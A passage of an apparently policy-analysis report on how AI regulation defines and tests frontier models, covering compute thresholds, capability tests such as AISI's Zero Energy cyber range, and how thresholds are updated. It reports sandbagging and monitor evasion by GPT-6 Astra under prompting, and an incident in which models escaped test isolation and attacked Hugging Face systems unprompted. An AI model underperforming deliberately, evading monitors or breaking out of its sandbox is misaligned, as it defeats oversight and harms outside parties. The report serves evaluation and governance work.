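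The specialists might also escape the term "general-purpose", because each could be too narrow to count as a general-purpose model even though the group could do almost anything. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI *system* as one based on a general-purpose AI *model*. On a literal reading, a broadly capable system made entirely of narrow models would be neither a general-purpose system nor a general-purpose model. A court might prefer to look at the whole, but the company would have a serious argument based on the text.

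The European Commission does not treat AI agents as a separate legal category. It expects that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and, because it usually has an interface, count as an AI system. That covers an agent built around one large model, but may not cover several specialized models working together.

The states define an AI model as a "machine-based system", which gives regulators a better argument. They could claim that all 20 specialists form one model trained with 1.6×10^26 operations. The company could reply that the law counts compute for "the original training run", in the singular, plus later modifications. The company's reading seems stronger, because 20 separate training runs are hard to describe as one run and its modifications.

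If several companies built the group, someone would also have to decide who its developer was. When a consortium has a single model built, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, but it may choose the consortium instead. Casper and colleagues define a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership, so that partners cannot divide their work to stay below a threshold. Companies that only used one another's published models, without a contract, would fall outside that definition. Casper and colleagues leave crowdsourced and federated projects, in which many participants contribute to one model, to more detailed standards.

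### Narrow biological models

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. A powerful model of this kind might help a specialist design a pathogen even if it could not answer a simple question in English. Its design might be conventional and its training easy to measure, yet it could fall outside most current laws because it is not general enough.

A developer could argue that a model trained only on genomes lacks the broad data, general output and adaptability that the state laws require of a foundation model. An official might answer that the genomes of thousands of species are broad data and that biology involves many different tasks. Even if the official won, the model would need more than 10^26 operations to count as a frontier model.

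The European Commission's guidelines usually class a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. They count computer code as text but do not mention genetic sequences. Their examples of models that are too narrow include one that only simulates weather or physical systems.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes two exceptions to the test. A model limited to one kind of data, such as text or images, can be general-purpose if that kind of data is flexible enough, and a model specially adapted for one task may also qualify. A biological model that could perform many unrelated tasks might therefore count, but one that only designed viral proteins almost certainly would not.

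Escaping the term "general-purpose" has larger consequences than falling below the compute threshold. The Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP only if they are general-purpose, so it could not use this power on a narrow model, however dangerous.

Executive Order 14110 avoided the problem by setting a separate, lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A developer could have escaped that threshold by adding enough other data that biological sequences no longer made up most of the total. None of the later American laws and proposals described above has a similar clause.

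### Hardware without countable operations

European law defines AI broadly, though its definition of an operation is narrow. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count quantum computers as machine-based systems, along with biological or organic systems that provide computing capacity. An AI that ran on living cells could therefore be an AI system under the EU AI Act.

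The presumption at 10^25 FLOP would be much harder to apply to AI trained on different kinds of hardware. The EU AI Act defines a floating-point operation as a mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as an integer scaled by an exponent. On a literal reading, training on an analogue chip or a quantum computer would total zero FLOP, because neither adding electrical currents nor manipulating quantum bits is such an operation.

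The same wording could cause problems on ordinary digital chips. American laws count "integer or floating-point operations", but the European definition leaves out operations that involve only integers. A developer that trained a model entirely in integer arithmetic could argue that it had used no FLOP. The Commission's guidelines count all operations equally whatever their floating-point precision, but this rule does not clearly cover integer operations.

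Regulators could try to convert the work into an equivalent number of digital operations, such as the number a conventional computer would need to simulate the machine. That might be reasonable for some analogue chips. But simulating even a modest quantum computer exactly can take an enormous number of operations, so a quantum computer that learned nothing useful might exceed the threshold many times over.

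The European Act could still cover a dangerous general-purpose model on hardware with no countable operations, because the Act's underlying test is capability and the Commission can designate models. The state laws classify frontier models only by counting operations, so such a model would fall outside them.

### Regulating the model, the system or the developer

*Beyond Training* observes that today's thresholds apply to the trained model. This works best when one company trains a model, finishes it and then releases it, because the company can test the model and protect its weights before anyone else uses it. It works badly for a model that never stops changing, or for a group whose abilities come from how its parts work together.

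Regulating whole systems would cover scaffolds and teams of models. Caparelli Piochi gives the hypothetical example of a cybersecurity agent built on a model below the compute threshold. The model alone scores below the level of concern, but with tools for running code and searching the web, it can repeatedly look for weaknesses and test attacks. Companies already combine models with such tools.

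The disadvantage is that thousands of businesses may build systems on one model, and most of them know little about how it works. Responsibility can also be hard to divide. *Beyond Training* distinguishes the developer who trains a model from the company that serves it, the user, and anyone who fine-tunes it or builds a scaffold. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, an application that produced obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because parts of their system had brought out the behaviour. A rule meant to prevent a catastrophe has to assign responsibility before any harm occurs, whereas a court can do so afterwards.

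Regulating developers avoids many of these boundary disputes. A company whose duties covered all its AI work would not need to decide whether 20 specialists were one model, or when a continual learner became a new one. Casper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider regulating developers or "model families", partly because separate duties for nearly identical models may be redundant. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole organisations, since harm can also arise from poor security, weak internal decisions or models that a company never releases.

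This approach suits ongoing duties such as audits, security and incident reporting. It is less suited to deciding whether a particular release is safe, which still requires someone to examine the model and the system around it. It also depends on identifying the right developers, and a loose group of small contributors might never reach a spending threshold.

A narrow biological model from a small laboratory could escape all three approaches. It would not be a general-purpose model, its developer would spend too little, and it might look harmless as a system until someone combined it with other tools. To cover it, lawmakers would need a separate rule based on the dangerous ability itself or on the kind of data used to train it.

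## Does a capability test still work when the system is built or used differently?

A law based on a dangerous ability would cover a narrow biological model of any size, from any developer, but only if someone could test for that ability. A threshold written in general terms may still apply after many changes in AI, but the test for it may not, because testers have to settle details that the threshold leaves open, such as how long the model may work and which tools it may use.

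### From a threshold to a test

Testers work back from a harm to a task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this threat modelling. Specialists trace how someone could use AI to cause a disaster until they reach steps specific enough to examine. One condition of OpenAI's Critical threshold, for example, is that a model can plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Testers can turn that into a task by building a well-defended network and telling the model to break in.

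Evaluators also need a pass mark, such as one success in ten attempts or eight in ten. They choose the model's tools and set its inference budget, usually a limit on tokens, hours or money. Then they try to elicit its best performance, and may switch off safeguards, rewrite the instructions, repair the scaffold or let the model try again, because a model that failed when its software crashed may still have the ability. Finally, someone has to judge whether the results meet the written threshold, since no test matches its wording exactly.

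Testing a model with its safeguards off measures what an attacker could gain by defeating them, rather than how well the safeguards work that month. This may seem unfair to a company that will never sell the model that way, but Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a general way around the safeguards of every system it examined.

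### The Zero Energy tests

AISI published its most demanding cyber test so far on December 1, 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login for the network. The model had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems and prove this by recovering an encoded form of the administrator's password. AISI told the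 model the goal but gave no advice on how to reach it.

Earlier AISI networks contained a weak route that the designers had left for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
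| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest successful run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI says the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI was referring to the condition about attacking a hardened target when given a general goal. The other condition, about finding and exploiting unknown flaws, would need different evidence.

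Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The network ran automatic security software, but nobody was watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as calling this a position of "assumed compromise". However, the models had no internet access.

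Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, a senior NCSC official, warning against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test is therefore good evidence about whether AI can break into a network that nobody is monitoring, but weak evidence about whether it can evade a skilled security team.

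#### Testing a deed without knowing the design

AISI could score a run by checking only whether the model had recovered the password, without knowing the model's parameter count, training compute or network type. A diffusion model, a group of small specialised models or a system that kept learning could take the same test, provided it could send commands to a computer and read the output.

The budget is more closely tied to present models. A limit of 100 million tokens would mean little for a system that did most of its reasoning without producing tokens. Limits in hours or dollars would be easier to apply to such a system, although both depend on the price and speed of the hardware.

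Even a threshold defined by what a system does can leave room for disagreement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI to test the model, reports that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Yet OpenAI reported that in assessments led by experts, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The targets differed, which may explain some of the conflict. In one of Irregular's published cases, the testers had disabled the browser's sandbox, which normally contains an attack. But the companies may also mean different things by "hardened", and a regulator would have to define the word regardless of the kind of AI being tested.

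Zero Energy is also less useful for thresholds based on uplift, such as Google's cyberattack threshold, because AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

### How budgets, attempts and tools change the result

The same models could have scored much worse on Zero Energy under tighter token or time limits. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million, at least six of the 12 successes would have become failures, unless the model had worked differently under that limit. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at least half its runs and GPT-6 Astra in fewer than half. A regulator using a 50 percent pass mark would then have classified the two models differently, although both can break into the network.

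AISI tested the effect of the token budget more directly on The Last Ones, an earlier simulation. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model generally had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI plotted the average number of steps each model completed against the tokens spent. The curves show how far a model got with 10 million tokens and with 100 million, and whether it had stalled or was still making progress when its budget ran out, which a single score would not show.

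Extra computation can matter as much as the difference between generations of models. Caparelli Piochi, in work for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, cites research in which smaller models that reasoned for longer outperformed models 14 times their size running at standard settings. A safety test at the standard setting would have underestimated the smaller models' capabilities.

The result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59 percent of attempts on average but solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Under a threshold of 75 percent, the model would count as safe by the first measure and dangerous by the second. The average is more relevant if an attacker has only one chance, while the share of scenarios solved at least once is more relevant if failed attempts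 take few resources and nobody notices them.

A series of failures can also mislead testers. If a model succeeds in a tenth of its attempts, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so a test with ten runs would often miss the ability. An attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 99.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95 percent confident of seeing at least one success from such a model, testers need 29 runs. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, that would come to about $12,400, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

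Caparelli Piochi describes a hypothetical cyber agent that combines several of these problems. Its model passes as safe when testers examine it alone at a standard budget. But a single task may involve hundreds of calls to the model, and a test of single answers examines each call separately. Because the example is hypothetical, it cannot show how often a safe score would turn into a dangerous one, but it does show why testers should always report the tools and budget as well as the model.

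A success shows that a system can do something, but a failure, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's, shows only that the system did not do it under the test conditions. According to Thesis9, AISI said the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. AISI also thought that better scaffolding or human guidance could improve the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling".

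### When a test reaches its ceiling

AISI took five months to build and secure Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it the first time it was used. Both models succeeded in every completed run, so their success rates cannot show which is more capable, though their times and costs can. AISI had also underestimated how fast cyber abilities were improving. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that later models "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend.

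Testers can sometimes apply a threshold even when a model gets the top score on a test. If the test is at least as hard as the task that defines the threshold, passing it shows that the model has reached the threshold, and testers do not need to know how much more the model could do. Top scores are a bigger problem when the test is easier than the threshold. Developers can use easy tests to rule out danger, since a model that cannot exploit a simple flaw is unlikely to break into a hardened system. Once models pass the easy test, it no longer rules out danger, and developers have to build a harder one.

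Replacing a test can make old and new scores hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the training data contained material from the test, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. *GPT-6 Astra*, on the noze company blog, gives the model's score on the new version as 39 percent. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Its score may have dropped because it had seen some of the old answers, because the new flaws were harder to exploit, or both.

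Testers can keep a test useful for more capable models by including tasks that current models cannot do. Irregular groups the challenges in its FrontierCyber test by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the "Elite" group. The predictions did not always match what was difficult for the model, however. Astra solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges but only 30 percent of the "Medium" ones. For a new kind of AI, the order of difficulty might even be reversed, so a model that failed the easier tasks might still complete a dangerous one.

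### When a model recognises the test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model might behave well because it has recognised a safety test, or it might fail a capability test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

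OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI based this mainly on experiments in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so the finding doesn't show how often Astra does this unprompted. Still, a tester who relies on a low score has to consider whether the model underperformed deliberately.

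High scores are harder to fake, but a model may get them in a way the testers did not intend. The setup error in Zero Energy gave the models an unplanned advantage, and AISI could describe the error's effect only because it examined how the models had used the network. Testers should check the record of each run as well as the final score.

Much of that record is now written reasoning, which can show that a model suspects a test, is holding back or has found a loophole. OpenAI measures how often its models write about how they will be graded or monitored, but this works only if the models put those thoughts into words. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. It found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary text. Caparelli Piochi adds that visible reasoning does not always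 match the factors that produced an answer.

If future models reason mostly in internal numbers, testers will lose more of this evidence. They could still see whether a model had broken into a network, so a success would be as strong a sign of danger as before. But a failure would be weaker evidence that the model is safe, because testers would have fewer ways to find out why it had failed.

### Margins, retests and tests of the whole system

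Developers can respond to these weaknesses by acting before a test proves that a model has crossed the threshold, as OpenAI did when it tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

A margin of this kind will sometimes burden developers of harmless models. It also has to be large enough to cover progress between tests. According to Transformer, AISI's doubling times refer to the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves. Over six months, task length would grow by a factor of 1.7 if it doubled every eight months, and by 2.4 if it doubled every 4.7 months. A developer that set its margin by the November estimate would have found it too small three months later. A new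 design could bring a larger jump that trends from older models would not predict.

Frequent retesting reduces the need to forecast. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, while a newer version with the same name completed it in six. That difference could be luck, since two equally capable versions would show a gap at least this large in favour of the newer one nearly a fifth of the time. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done and which a regulator relying on the older results would have missed.

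Changes to the system built around a model can matter as much as changes to its weights. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and by the end of the month had added a section to its safety report about Dots, always-on agents powered by the same model. A rule that required new tests only after further training would not have required any for Dots.

Caparelli Piochi would require developers to test for dangerous abilities at the largest inference budget their service allows. This is practical when a company runs the model on its own computers and can enforce the limit. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can exceed that budget and build a different scaffold, so the developer would have no maximum to test at. Even a company that controls its service cannot try every set of tools its customers may connect, but it could test a few strong general-purpose scaffolds and add a margin for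 the rest.

Tests of a finished product can find problems that tests of its parts miss. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the testers found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. When they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent through its instructions, the attack worked about half the time. This tested the product's security, not dangerous abilities, but in both cases parts that look harmless separately may be dangerous together.

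### Evidence from people and incidents

An uplift study measures what people can do with a model. Researchers give one group access to the model and another group only ordinary resources, such as the internet, then compare how well the two groups do. The method works for any system that people can use, whatever its design, and it fits thresholds that refer to helping novices.

Transformer reports that AISI found non-experts were almost five times as likely to write workable laboratory instructions for recreating a virus with AI models as with only the internet. AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. These tests come closer to measuring the harm than a biology exam does, because participants have to understand the model's advice and use it.

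But a ratio alone cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold. A fivefold rise in success could be from 1 to 5 percent or from 15 to 75 percent, and the second would matter far more to someone judging whether a model "significantly" helps. Writing instructions is also only one step towards making a weapon, and researchers cannot ethically let participants attempt the whole process. The results also depend on how well people use the model. Novices who have never worked with an AI agent may get little from it at first and much more after practice, so an old study may underestimate the uplift even if the model has not changed. For abilities that need no human user, such as those the Astra models used to attack Zero Energy, a direct test is cheaper and more relevant.

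Incidents provide evidence from conditions that testers did not choose. The Hugging Face incident began during OpenAI's cyber tests, when models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The test's designers had planned to measure whether the models could exploit software, but they learned that the models could also defeat the test's own security, which no score would have recorded.

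Incident reports arrive after the event, and companies can report only what they notice, so the reports are a poor substitute for testing before release. They can still improve the next test. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in an incident and added decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra may have become better at respecting limits, or it may have recognised the decoys. OpenAI later added a warning to its safety report that a model with no observed failures may still behave unreliably in other settings.

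## How are definitions kept up to date, and who decides?

AISI can replace a cyber test as soon as models begin to solve it. But a legal threshold stays in force until someone with the authority changes it, which can take years. Governments faced this problem long before AI, in export controls on supercomputers and in the treaty that bans chemical weapons.

### Supercomputer export controls

The United States restricts exports of very fast computers because buyers could use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. In the 1990s officials rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, using a formula based on its processors. Exporters needed a licence to sell a computer above a certain rating to any of about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia. The government repeatedly raised the limit for those countries.

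| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 and 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 and 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for both |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 11 months. A 1997 law made it harder to keep the rules up to date. It required exporters to notify the government before selling computers above a set rating to these countries, and the president could raise that rating only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

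Most of the increases were a response to faster chips. By 1999 a desktop computer could exceed the limit, and Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as the first personal computer that the government classed as a weapon. But raising the limit did not stop buyers from ordering machines that were each below it and connecting them after delivery into a cluster that worked on one problem. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, concluded that controls on individual machines could not prevent this. A compute threshold for AI would have the same weakness, because a company could build a powerful system from many small models.

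In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance (APP), which counts floating-point operations per second on 64-bit numbers:

APP = 0.9 × (speed of vector processors) + 0.3 × (speed of other processors)

A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector machine would reach it at a peak speed of about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and any other machine at 2.5 trillion. The new measure therefore explicitly depended on processor design, and it too could become outdated if designs changed.

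*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* uses this history to argue for fast updates. Faster updates would not have been enough, though, if an official could change only the number, because that could not have addressed clusters. The problem with AI is also partly the opposite. Ordinary computers improved until the export controls covered machines that posed no special danger, whereas better training methods let dangerous AI models stay below a compute threshold. Raising the threshold would make that worse, yet the FRONTIER Act would let an official raise it but not lower it.

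### A general ban and a list of chemicals

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons to include any toxic chemical and its precursors, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Permitted purposes include medicine, industry, and research into protection against chemical weapons, as long as the type and quantity of the chemical are consistent with them. The definition names no substance, so it covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

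Inspectors need something more specific, because they cannot visit every factory that handles a toxic substance. The treaty therefore has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection, though its ban also covers toxic chemicals that are not listed. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules. A country may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, and only for a few permitted purposes.

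Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret, and the agents were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. In March 2018, attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Dawn Sturgess died that July after coming into contact with the agent. The attack violated the treaty even though the agent was unlisted, because the general ban depends on a chemical's intended purpose. But countries had no duty to declare Novichok agents under Schedule 1, and inspectors had no routine way to check for them.

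On November 27, 2019, the treaty's members agreed to add Novichok agents and another group of nerve agents to Schedule 1, the first additions ever made to the treaty's lists. The change took effect on June 7, 2020, 27 months after the attack. The delay was tolerable because the agents were already illegal. If the ban had covered only listed chemicals, it would not have covered the one used in the attack.

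An AI law could copy this structure by defining the danger in general terms and using compute to decide which developers must report. The general definition would have to describe what a model can do rather than its purpose, because a developer may build a general-purpose model for lawful reasons and still give it the ability to break into computer networks. A general ban also has limits, since the Convention made the Salisbury attack illegal but did not lead inspectors to the agent beforehand.

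### Who can change an AI threshold

Some officials can change a numerical threshold in AI rules for everyone, while others can decide only about one model at a time.

| Method | Who decides | What can change | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| European delegated act | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | The compute threshold, benchmarks and indicators | Usually at least three months after the Commission adopts it |
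| SB 53's annual review | The Department of Technology recommends, the legislature decides | Definitions of frontier models and their developers | A yearly report, then a new law |
| US federal agency rule | An agency authorised by Congress | Whatever the statute allows | Six months to more than four years |
| European designation | The Commission | The status of one model | No fixed period |
| June 2026 executive order | The NSA director | Whether one model is a "covered frontier model" | No fixed period |

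#### The European threshold

Under Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 FLOP through a delegated act, an amendment to a law that the legislature has authorised the Commission to make. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three more.

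The threshold should reflect the state of the art, and the Act gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to change it. The Commission would have to raise the threshold as companies used more compute if it wanted to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues recommended, but it would have to lower the threshold to cover capable models trained efficiently, such as DeepSeek-R1. The power to add benchmarks and indicators could help, because the Commission could leave the threshold unchanged and give other evidence more weight.

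In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the European threshold, which dated from 2023, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. The Commission does not appear to have changed it since. In July, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* still gave it as 10^25.

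An outdated threshold became more important on August 2, when the Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI urged regulators to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That would partly make up for a threshold that covers too many models. The Act's provisions for rebuttal and designation may also explain why the Commission has felt less pressure to change the number. However, providers must still notify the Commission and prepare documents under the threshold, even though its enforcement staff might largely ignore it.

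#### California's annual review

SB 53 gives state officials much less power. It requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, a duty the Governor of California (2025) highlighted when he signed the bill. The recommendations become law only if the legislature passes a new bill and the governor signs it.

An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" through rulemaking, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted law left that decision to lawmakers. This protects companies from sudden changes by an official, but a threshold could remain in force for years after the department recommends replacing it.

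The department must examine whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still reflect technological developments, the scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards. Its first report, which will be the official review of the threshold of 10^26 operations, is due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. In August 2026, that entry in the state's register of agency reports showed no reports filed.

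### California's other review and the Hugging Face incident

Governor Newsom ordered a separate, faster review on September 18, 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently escaped from testing environments and attacked outside websites and companies. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he gave two state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes to the law.

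California's Government Operations Agency prepared *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The state described the report's recommendations on November 18 in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

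Neither this announcement nor CalMatters' list of the recommendations includes a change to the 10^26 threshold. But the announcement describes proposed standards that "all AI companies must follow". If the legislature took that literally, developers would have to meet those standards however little compute they used. Other recommendations apply only to developers of large systems, so lawmakers would still need a way to identify those developers.

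The review deals with the Hugging Face incident by recommending changes to what companies must report. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the incident as an example of the loss-of-control events that the September order was meant to add to the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The November recommendations would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

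McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because of the compute threshold. CalMatters blames the narrow definition of a reportable incident, which it says covers only events involving death, injury or "materialization of a catastrophic risk". Changing only one of these could leave a gap. If California lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, a developer whose agent broke into another company without hurting anyone might still have nothing to report. Widening only the definition of an incident would still leave the developer of a model trained with 8×10^25 operations outside the law.

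The Department of Technology's report, due in January, could address the compute threshold, but the legislature would have to combine that report's recommendations with those in the November report. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start work on the November report with lawmakers in January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

#### Who checks the companies

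The November recommendations would also change who judges AI models. California would license independent auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked expertise or independence. CalMatters reports that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories so that the laboratories would keep working with them.

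Who chooses the auditor matters when a definition depends on judgment. If an auditor has to decide whether a model gives "expert-level assistance", a company has a reason to prefer auditors who interpret those words narrowly. Having the state assign auditors would weaken that incentive, but the state would need enough qualified people.

Qualified experts are scarce, and some who advise governments later join AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, notes that one member of its writing group, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic, and that an adviser, Dean Ball, has moved to OpenAI. Another member of the writing group, Michael Chen, has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. A state that relies on expert judgment has to find experts who can remain independent, although these moves do not show that anyone's advice was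 biased.

*Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" behind these choices. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to reduce the problem by making companies disclose information that lawmakers can use to improve the rules. But most of that information will come from developers the law already covers. The state will learn much less about dangerous models below the compute threshold, and it would need that information to decide whether the threshold is too high.

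### Legal limits on US federal agencies

If Congress wrote a frontier AI definition into a statute, it could let an agency fill in and update the details. The agency would usually have to do this through notice and comment, in which it publishes a proposed rule, collects and answers public comments, and publishes the final rule. The final rule normally takes effect at least 30 to 60 days later. The White House may also review an economically significant rule, which typically adds several months.

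*Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites agency estimates of six months to more than four years for the whole process. The average was 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. If AI training became three times as efficient each year, as in the earlier examples, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about five in 1.5 years and 47 in 3.5 years. A threshold based on the best evidence available when the agency began would be far out of date by the time it was published.

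The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule under Executive Order 14110 in September 2024, but had not made it final when President Trump revoked the order the following January. The order's interim threshold of 10^26 operations therefore stayed in place until the revocation.

#### Faster procedures

An agency can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause", such as an urgent threat to national security. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. A court also accepted weekly rules on the volume of certain farm products, because officials could not predict the weather and the market a month ahead. An AI agency might make a similar argument about a sudden advance in training, but it would be less sure of winning than if Congress had authorised a fast procedure in advance.

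Congress could speed up an agency's updates to a definition by setting a deadline or by letting the agency put a rule into effect before taking comments. It could also refer to a standard that another organisation keeps up to date. The federal definition of a "drug", for example, refers to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference work that experts revise. Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that a statute can adopt future versions of a standard automatically, whereas a regulation must specify one version.

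A statute could define a dangerous cyber capability by reference to the current edition of a government test. Whoever maintained the test could then replace it without waiting for Congress if every new model passed. But they could also bring companies under the law or release them from it by changing the test, so Congress would need to limit what they could change and how often.

#### Loper Bright

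Until 2024, federal courts often had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as Chevron deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now decide for themselves what a statute means, although an agency may persuade them that its reading is best.

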